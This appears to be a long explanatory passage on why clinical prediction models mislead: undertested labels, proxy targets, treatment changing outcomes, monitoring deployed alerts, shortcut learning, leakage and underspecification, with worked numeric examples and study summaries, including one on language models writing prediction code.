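Each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a sick patient whom nobody tests gets a label of 0. Developers include untested patients in the training data because a model trained only on tested patients may not work for the untested majority.

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, in both group A and group B. Doctors test 90% of these patients in group A and 50% in group B. The test is always right, and the doctors have no other clue to who is ill. The records will then show the disease in 18% of group A and 10% of group B. A model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart, even indirectly through data such as postcodes, will learn those rates and predict half the true risk for group B.

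A calibration check will not expose the error, because the data used for the check come from the same records. Of every 100 patients in group B with a predicted risk of 10%, ten will have a recorded diagnosis. If doctors use the model to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer people in group B, and the next set of training data will contain fewer of that group's cases.

Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups and "undertesting" for a difference between patients at equal risk. The distinction matters because doctors should test higher-risk groups more often. The researchers also proved that undertesting does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. Accuracy does not differ if the groups have the same mix of recorded characteristics and the same risk for any given characteristics, though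 the researchers think this is unlikely in practice. Under some further assumptions, accuracy does not differ if the undertested group is at lower risk.

Equal ranking is a low standard, however. In the example above, a model that could not tell two groups of equal size apart would give everyone a risk of 14%, which is too low for both groups.

Heavy use of health care can also distort what a model predicts. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. The checklist attributes this to heavy use of health care, since none of the three is relevant to stroke. People who see doctors often are probably also more likely to have a mild stroke diagnosed.

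One response is to train only on tested patients. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), this can in theory recover the true risk but may not correct the bias in the labels. The paper proposes estimating labels for untested patients instead of assuming they are healthy.

### How teams choose a target

Data scientists usually adapt the prediction target to the data they can get. Passi and Barocas spent eighteen months observing a company's data-science team, which repeatedly redefined its task as it learned what data existed and which outcomes it could predict. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) recounts this fieldwork and adds interviews with 15 data scientists, seven in healthcare and eight in education. The interviewees weighed five criteria when choosing what to predict.

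| Criterion | Question | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the label capture what the project wants to know? | Time spent in an emergency department also depends on staffing and crowding |
| Predictability | Can a model predict it accurately? | One interviewee replaced a heart outcome with a kidney outcome |
| Simplicity | Can colleagues understand and maintain it? | An education team dropped a model with several outcomes because the code was unreliable |
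| Portability | Will other sites have the same data? | A veterinary project used coarse health records that many clinics could supply |
| Resources | What will it cost to build and maintain? | An education team made do with existing test scores to spare pupils more tests |

Interviewees were stricter about predictability than about validity, on which they were flexible. One, who worked in education, used an AUROC of 0.7 as the cutoff for going ahead with a project. Guerdan and colleagues think people set fixed limits for performance because it is easy to reduce to one number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence.

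In the kidney example, the interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, which proved hard to predict. Kidney function was easier, but its definition was closely related to blood measurements that the model used as inputs, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything useful. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for clinical use.

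Guerdan and colleagues call the lowering of a standard over successive changes "standard erosion". Suppose a team starts by predicting need for care and gets an AUROC of 0.66. It switches to predicting hospital admission and gets 0.72, then to total cost and gets 0.80. Each change looks like progress to anyone who follows only the AUROC, but it takes the team further from the question the programme was meant to answer.

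Another healthcare interviewee abandoned a project whose results looked good. The model was supposed to flag coeliac disease among all patients at a general clinic, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, so the model might not work for everyone else. This problem was not visible in the performance figures, and the interviewee noticed it because of a personal interest in biostatistics. Only after the project ended did the interviewee learn that statisticians had suitable methods for such data.

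These interviews show how targets drift, but not how often. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, and the accounts depend on what those people remembered and chose to tell.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Teams could check for such a substitution by testing whether a model predicts an unintended outcome better than the intended one. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, makes this a statistical test. The team names a permitted outcome, a reasonable proxy for the target, and a forbidden one. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should predict depression better than it predicts chronic pain, because the two may need different treatment.

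The test takes a finished model and people for whom both outcomes are on record, and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Using some of these people, fit a curve that converts the model's scores into probabilities of the permitted outcome, and a separate curve for the forbidden outcome.
2. For each remaining person, calculate the error, or loss, for both outcomes. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. The loss is 0.22 if p was 80% and 2.30 if it was 10%.
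3. Subtract each person's loss for the permitted outcome from the loss for the forbidden one.
4. Test whether these differences tend to be above zero by more than chance would explain.

If they do, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting the wrong thing or the sample may be too small. The test works only for yes-or-no outcomes, and it assumes that the permitted outcome reflects the target better than the forbidden one does. The team also has to come up with the forbidden outcome on its own.

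Coston tried the test on law-school admissions and criminal justice, but not on health data. One model, trained to predict law students' first-year grades, did not pass the test for race. It had an AUROC of 0.63 for those grades and 0.89 for whether a student was white.

That result partly reflects a weakness in the method. Very rare and very common outcomes have low losses even when a model's scores are unrelated to them. In the law-school data 93% of people were white, so giving everyone a 93% chance of being white produces an average loss of only 0.25, compared with 0.69 for giving everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades. Fitting separate curves does not remove this difference. The AUROC of 0.89 shows that the law-school scores were related to race, but a medical model could fail the test merely because the forbidden outcome was much rarer than the permitted one. A hospital could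 reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that are equally common, such as being among the costliest 10% of patients and among the sickest 10%.

The care-management algorithm would probably have failed such a test if cost were the forbidden outcome. It might have passed if the forbidden outcome were race, because a model can predict illness better than race and still overlook sicker Black patients. Passing also doesn't show that the permitted proxy is a good one. Coston makes this point about re-arrest, which is a poor measure of crime because many crimes go undetected and the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

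### If no target is perfect

Data scientists can reasonably reply that perfect targets are never available. The interviewee who had worked on coeliac disease told Guerdan and colleagues, "Ultimately, you can't create data that don't exist." The researchers agree that rigid planning rules would not work for teams that must reuse existing records, and they describe improvised solutions that worked. The veterinary data scientist went through 20 to 30 rounds of corrections with a vet to define animal diseases, and accepted that 10% of cases would remain mislabelled. A hospital that waited for a true measure of need would never build a model, and its present way of choosing patients might be worse than a model with an imperfect target.

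This is a good argument for using imperfect labels, but a team should still find out how imperfect they are. Obermeyer and colleagues compared three labels using data from one hospital, and any team with similar records could do the same. A team that has a trustworthy measure for only some of its patients can use those patients to check a label that is easier to obtain, as two of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees did.

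A better label may also come from patients themselves. Adebamowo and colleagues cite a study by Pierson and others, who trained a model to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients felt. Its severity measure accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than radiologists' standard grades did.

Teams can also state the compromise openly. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, published as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, the people who document a dataset should explain who chose its labels and how the labels were produced, and identify any proxies. Adebamowo and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether a negative label could mean that nobody tested the patient. If a proxy supports only a narrower claim than the study makes, they would restrict the claim and keep the study. A vendor could then still sell a cost model,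 but only as a forecast of cost. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that teams set a minimum standard for each criterion before they start, which would make it harder to trade validity for a better AUROC.

Careful documentation does not solve the problem of undertesting, because a hospital cannot compare a label with the truth for patients whom nobody tested. It would have to test some of those patients, ideally a random sample, and most of the tests would find nothing.

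## What happens when treatment changes the outcome being predicted?

Health records show how patients fared with the care they received, so the recorded outcomes depend partly on the treatment decisions made at the time. This decision dependency causes problems whenever a hospital wants to use a model to change those decisions. Although a hospital can test a random sample of patients to find out how many are ill, it usually can't withhold treatment at random to learn how many would have died without it.

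### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The best-known case is a 1990s project that aimed to safely treat as many pneumonia patients as possible at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models from the records of 14,199 people admitted to 78 US hospitals, of whom about 11% died. The models predicted survival well. Seven of them each identified a lowest-risk tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, of whom no more than two died.

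One method used in the project produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care.

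This explanation came from the doctors. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the researchers recall asking about the rule at the next project meeting and hearing that it was probably a true pattern. The study's data could not confirm the explanation because the 46 variables describe patients around the time of admission and don't include intensive care.

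The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read as rules. On one dataset they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided not to use them on patients. It knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern, but could not tell which other groups the networks might wrongly rate as low-risk. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived because doctors treated them aggressively. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see its weight for asthma and change it.

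Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It again rated patients with asthma as lower risk, along with patients who had chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause and suggested editing the model's terms for those conditions if further investigation confirmed it.

Such editing works only when a pattern looks odd to someone. Suppose intensive care had cut a group's death rate from 40% to 20%. The model would still rate the group as riskier than average, as doctors would expect, so nobody would have a reason to question its estimate, even though the group's risk without intensive care would be twice as high.

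Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, raise a more basic objection to the editing, which is that the model predicted survival with usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know about survival at home. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption failed for asthma patients, and changing the model's weight for asthma replaces a wrong number with a guess. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) called the unedited model good for health insurers, who need to know what happens under usual care, but said it needs repair before it guides treatment.

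### Risk under past care and risk without treatment

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 16% of pneumonia patients with asthma die without intensive care and 5% die with it, and that 90% receive it. Their recorded death rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 16% = 6.1%, while other patients die at a rate of 11%. A model trained on these records will rank asthma patients as the safer group. If the hospital stops sending them to intensive care as a result, deaths per 1,000 asthma patients will rise from 61 to 160.

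Statisticians write the two risks differently. X is what the hospital knows about a patient, T is whether the patient received the treatment (1 for yes, 0 for no), and Y is the recorded outcome, here death. Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have had without the treatment. E[ ] means an average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a risk.

- E[Y | X] is the risk under past care, 6.1% for asthma patients.
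- E[Y(0) | X] is the risk without the treatment, 16% for asthma patients.

Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for patients with characteristics X under the care they actually received. To decide who needs intensive care, a doctor needs E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is a patient's outcome without intensive care. But Y(0) is missing from the records of everyone who received that care.

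One way to estimate it is to train the model only on untreated patients:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first step assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same X would have fared the same without treatment. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability. The second step assumes consistency, meaning that an untreated patient's recorded outcome equals Y(0).

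The other way, inverse-propensity weighting, keeps the original mix of patients by making each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who were treated. If p₀(X) is the share of patients with characteristics X who went untreated, each untreated patient gets a weight w of 1 ÷ p₀(X), and each treated patient gets a weight of 0:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[wY(0) | X] = E[wY | X]

The first step holds because, among patients with the same X, the weights average 1 and, by conditional ignorability, are unrelated to Y(0). The second step holds because treated patients have a weight of 0, and for untreated patients Y equals Y(0). In the example, one asthma patient in ten went untreated, so each untreated asthma patient counts ten times.

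| Asthma patients | Number | Deaths | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 900 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| No intensive care | 100 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 61 | | 160 |

Both methods correctly give a death rate of 16%, from 16 deaths among 100 untreated patients or 160 weighted deaths among 1,000. But both would be wrong if doctors had kept only the mildest cases out of intensive care. If 6% of those patients died, both methods would give 6%, and the hospital could not detect the error unless its records also showed how ill each patient was. Both methods also assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which may be untrue when intensive care is full.

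Both methods also need overlap, meaning some untreated patients of every kind for whom the hospital wants a prediction. If doctors had sent 99% of the 1,000 asthma patients to intensive care, only ten would be left untreated, and a single death among them would move the estimate by ten percentage points. If they had sent everyone, the first method would have no patients to learn from and the second would divide by zero. The pneumonia project had no overlap for the question it really needed to answer, which was who would survive at home. All of its patients had been in hospital, so no method could have learned the answer from its records alone.

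### Language models asked to write the code

Data scientists increasingly use language models to write prediction programs. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether these programs estimate the right risk. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a dataset description and ten sample rows, and asked for a program that predicts an outcome. Each model answered each version of the request 30 times.

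The healthcare task used a synthetic version of the data behind the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. The model was meant to help choose patients for extra care, so the intended target was each patient's cost if they were not enrolled. The researchers accepted code that used either method above. They also accepted code that fitted one model to all patients, with enrolment as an input, and then set enrolment to "no" for every prediction.

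| What the healthcare request contained | Correct code, six models tested in August 2026 | Correct code, five newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0% | 2% |
| Plain description of how enrolment affects costs and how the hospital will use the predictions | 57% | 99% |
| Instruction to train only on patients who were not enrolled | 100% | 100% |
| Target, assumption and method | 100% | 100% |

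In 40% of the newer models' unguided healthcare responses (60 of 150), the text described how enrolment had affected the recorded costs, but the code did not account for it. Only 25 of those 60 responses included a warning that the program did not estimate what costs would have been without enrolment.

The same test gave different results in other fields. Without guidance, the newer models produced correct code in 23% of responses about child protection and 78% of those about job training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on the job-training data because it is a standard example in research on cause and effect and may have appeared in the models' training data. If so, success on a famous dataset is weak evidence that the models will succeed on a hospital's own data.

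The 2% result on the healthcare task is less damning than it sounds. The unguided request was for a model of the recorded outcome and didn't mention cost without enrolment, so a program that predicted recorded costs arguably did what the user asked. Only about 0.9% of patients in the data were enrolled, so the two quantities would be close for most people. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the code without running it, so the experiment doesn't show how far off the predictions would have been. Although Opus 4.8 was also one of the tested models, its judgements of the code matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 responses from a sample of newer models.

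Correct code can still produce misleading results if its assumptions are false. When the request said to train only on patients who were not enrolled, just 3% of the older AI models' healthcare responses and 11% of the newer models' stated any of the method's assumptions. Analysts may not supply the missing assumptions themselves. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been instructed to favour.

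### High risk and likely benefit

Even a perfect estimate of risk without treatment can direct treatment to the wrong patients. What a patient gains is the difference between two risks:

benefit = E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X]

Here Y(1) is the outcome with treatment. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two equally large groups.

| Group | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Events prevented per 100 patients treated |
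|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 8% | 12 |

A risk model selects group A, although treating group B would prevent six times as many events. The disease in group A might be too advanced for the treatment to work. Ranking by risk is reasonable when a treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the patients at highest risk then gain the most. A hospital needs separate evidence that its treatment works this way, because an accurate risk model doesn't show that it does.

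Predicting benefit is harder than predicting risk because it requires comparable treated and untreated patients of every kind, and no record shows the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. Staff must also act on the result. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers could see which programme was likely to help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored the recommendations.

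### When a good alert looks wrong

Decision dependency returns once a model is in use, because its predictions influence treatment. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients who each have a 30% risk of a serious complication, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk. Because of the alert, 15 patients have the complication instead of 30, but anyone who only compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes will conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two.

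The distortion also affects other measures. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients whom the model does not flag, and 18 of them have the complication.

| Per 1,000 patients | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown and acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 30 | 15 |
| Events among the 900 others | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 45% |

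The model and the patients are identical in both columns. A hospital that looked only at the right-hand column might switch off an alert that was working. It might also retrain the model on the new records, and the model would then predict a 15% risk for the flagged patients. If the alert threshold were 20%, their alerts would stop, doctors would no longer treat them early, and the 30 events would return.

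Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used simulations to show how treatment changes a model's measured performance. They altered a published model's test records as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The AUROC fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the predictions had not changed. In another simulation, when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

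### When a harmful model looks right

The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre reserves it for the patients likely to live longest. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, since patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

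With invented numbers for 100 patients in each group, the result looks like this:

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUROC for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The model's AUROC improves even though twenty more patients die within six months, because the deaths make the two groups easier to tell apart. A team that monitored only the AUROC would report a success.

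van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUROC means in a simplified setting, where the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat once they use the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
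| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals could get the answer from this table, because past treatment usually varied between patients and the AUROC can change for other reasons, such as drift in the patient population. The table is more useful as proof that a rising AUROC can accompany either benefit or harm. The evidence for harmful cases is theoretical so far. The researchers note that doctors use survival scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, but don't show that those scores have harmed anyone.

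Calibration isn't enough to judge a model either. The researchers proved, for the same setting, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if using it doesn't change treatment, or changes it only where treatment doesn't affect the outcome. If a group had a 30% risk before launch and has a 30% risk afterwards, using the model has not changed that group's outcomes. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far, because it overlooks models meant to spare patients unnecessary care. If the pneumonia project had sent low-risk patients home and they had survived just as often, its model would have stayed calibrated while saving money and keeping people out of hospital.

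van Amsterdam and colleagues also suggest that the low AUROC in the 2021 Michigan test of Epic's sepsis alert could partly reflect patients whom the alert had helped. They offer no evidence that it did. The cultures and antibiotics that an alert prompts can also distort the measurement in the other direction.

### Measuring a model that is already in use

One remedy is to withhold the model's output for a random subset of patients and measure its performance on them. Their outcomes show how good the predictions are when nobody acts on them, without any assumptions about why doctors treat some patients and not others. But Ansari and colleagues point out that once clinicians rely on a tool, hiding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of care.

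The harm from hiding alerts can be estimated from the example above, in which the model flags one patient in ten. To measure the positive predictive value of 30% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 320 flagged patients whose alerts nobody saw. If it hid the model's output for a tenth of all patients, it would need about 32,000 patients in total to reach that number. Unless doctors spotted the danger themselves, about 48 of the 320 would have a complication that an alert would have prevented. Hiding the output for a smaller share of patients would spread the same harm over a longer period, during which a faulty model could stay in use.

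Causal adjustment avoids hiding anything. The hospital estimates how many events the alerts prevented and adds them back to the records:

true positive predictive value = (events among flagged patients + events prevented) ÷ flagged patients

true sensitivity = 1 − events among unflagged patients ÷ (all recorded events + events prevented)

With 15 events prevented, these give (15 + 15) ÷ 100 = 30% and 1 − 18 ÷ (33 + 15) = 62.5%, the same as when the alerts were hidden. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the estimates were close to the true values.

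Nobody can count prevented events, so the hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works and how much more of it patients received because of the alerts. If doctors give the treatment mainly to the sickest patients, it will look less effective than it is unless the analysis accounts for everything that influenced their choice, which no test can confirm. If the hospital estimated five prevented events when the true number was 15, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 20%, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. The method also covers only models that make one prediction per patient and influence doctors through alerts alone, which excludes Epic's sepsis model because it keeps rescoring each patient.

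Changes in patient outcomes alone are not a reliable test of a model's accuracy. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may fail to improve even when the model is accurate, and may improve because of the season or some other change in care.

A randomised trial can separate these effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving some clinicians, chosen at random, access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Cooper and colleagues had proposed the same design for pneumonia in 1997. It leaves every decision with a doctor. They considered it unethical to choose at random which patients to send home, because some severely ill people would have gone without the hospital care they needed.

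Such a trial is easiest to justify at launch, when nobody yet knows whether the model helps. It could also supply the estimate of prevented events that causal adjustment needs, so the hospital could keep monitoring the model afterwards without hiding alerts. The estimate would hold only while the treatment and doctors' responses to the alerts stayed much the same.

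## Why do models rely on clues that have nothing to do with the disease?

Treatment can also mislead a model by leaving visible traces in the data. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect drains instead of collapsed lungs. A clue that predicts the label in the development data but has nothing to do with the disease is called a shortcut.

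*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital would want the model for untreated patients, since a collapsed lung can kill if left untreated.

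Any clue that reduces errors on the development data is useful in training, so a chest drain is as useful as a sign of the disease itself if it predicts the label equally well. Testing on held-out images from the same source can't expose the problem, because drains accompany collapsed lungs as often in those images as in the training images.

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier test of how these markings affected a model for telling moles from melanomas. The model rated several harmless moles as more serious when there were markings next to them, and its specificity dropped significantly.

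A model may do much worse on a hidden subgroup, a set of patients within one label who have not been labelled separately. Patients without a drain are one example. Shortcuts are only one cause of such gaps. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures, which are harder to see and made up only 6% of the cases.

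### Models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana for an outside test. Of the 158,323 images in total, 34% of those from Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of the others. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

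A network trained on both the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources combined, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. It also scored much lower on each of its two sources separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Much of its high combined score came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

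Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

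| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, new images from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on data from the hospitals it was trained on. Its results in Indiana were no better, and probably worse. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 either way. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in performance at a new hospital would be on its own, because the researchers changed only the pneumonia rates.

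A model can learn irrelevant clues even when all its training data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

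### The COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, many developers got X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Every systematic difference between the two sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 NIH images. They also built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

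DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on either dataset had an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources, but 0.76 or 0.70 on images from the other dataset, depending on which was used for training. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the models lost about half or more of their predictive ability. The gap remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the datasets might have defined the disease differently, as published images tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests.

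They then edited images to find out which clues affected the model's estimates. In one example, they replaced the left–right marker on a negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another image also raised the estimate, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

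Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2021) report in *How I failed machine learning in medical imaging* that Roberts and others reviewed 62 published studies of machine learning for COVID-19 imaging and found no model with potential for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason for the shortage of usable models, and warns that more data does not necessarily help. If the new images have the same flaw as the old ones, they only give the model more examples of the shortcut.

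### Leakage

Leakage, the use of information that would not be available at the time of the prediction, can enter a project based on patient records in several ways:

- The inputs include something that staff recorded too late, such as a discharge diagnosis or, in Epic's first sepsis model, an antibiotic order.
- The inputs include part of the label, such as the creatinine result that defines a kidney injury.
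- One patient's admissions appear in both the training and the test data, so the model can learn to recognise the patient instead of the illness.
- The developer uses all the records to choose inputs or fill in missing values before setting the test patients aside. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite brain-scan studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that selected their inputs this way.
- The developer keeps adjusting the model after seeing its test results, until the test patients have in effect become training data.

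Leakage and shortcuts both inflate test results, but a shortcut can keep working after launch at the hospital that supplied the data. The style of a marker, for example, is still in the image when the model makes its prediction. Leaked information is unavailable from the first day of use, even at that hospital. The chest drain has features of both. It is visible in X-rays of treated patients, but a patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung doesn't have one yet.

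Developers can prevent most leakage by checking when each value entered the record and by setting aside the test patients before doing anything else, but neither precaution stops a model from learning a shortcut.

### Equal test scores, different models

When several clues predict the label equally well, the development data do not determine which one a model will use. This problem is called underspecification, and it means that models with equal test scores can behave differently once deployed. In a made-up example, a test set contains 100 collapsed lungs, 80 of them with a chest drain. Model A relies on the lung itself, while model B relies mainly on the drain.

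| Collapsed lungs detected | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with a drain | 64 | 76 |
| 20 without a drain | 16 | 4 |
| All 100 in the test set | 80 | 80 |
| 100 new patients, none with a drain | 80 | 20 |

Both models have a sensitivity of 80% in the test, so the developer has no reason to prefer one over the other. In an emergency department, model A would miss 20 of 100 collapsed lungs and model B would miss 80.

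A developer can get different models from the same setup because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values and the order of the images. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) note in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that some algorithms trained in identical circumstances make different decisions. Similarly, DeGrave says in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that one published set of training directions can produce "a whole range of models".

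The COVID-19 experiments offer some evidence of this. When DeGrave and colleagues repeated the training, the AUROC typically varied by less than 0.01 on images from the same source, but by 0.04 or 0.05 at new hospitals. Some of the larger variation is probably due to chance, because each repetition also used a different random selection of test images. Still, a hospital that saw only the same-source results would think the models were interchangeable.

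### Do larger and newer models still take shortcuts?

The early experiments used networks trained for a few specific diagnoses. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model that is trained on a broad collection of images or text and can be adapted to many tasks. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models still rely on clues unrelated to the disease, although the evidence is stronger for tissue slides than for X-rays.

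In pathology, a foundation model converts each slide image into a list of numbers, and images with similar numbers count as neighbours. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared how often an image's 50 nearest neighbours shared its cancer type with how often they shared its hospital. Only one of the models grouped images more by cancer type than by hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) identified the hospital with 93–99% accuracy from the numbers produced by nine of the ten models it tested.

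A model can contain information about the hospital without using it, but the study also traced diagnostic errors to similar-looking images from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a later comparison of 20 models in which performance still dropped after correcting for staining and other differences between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that even in models that did well on average, hospital-related differences outweighed the biology for some images.

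*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned by matching images with text. All six did worse on images without chest drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the output of one of the six, MedCLIP. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in 2019. Pedersen and colleagues see signs of a shortcut in how the model's confidence develops, but this is weak evidence. A program had generated the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed an unlabelled drain.

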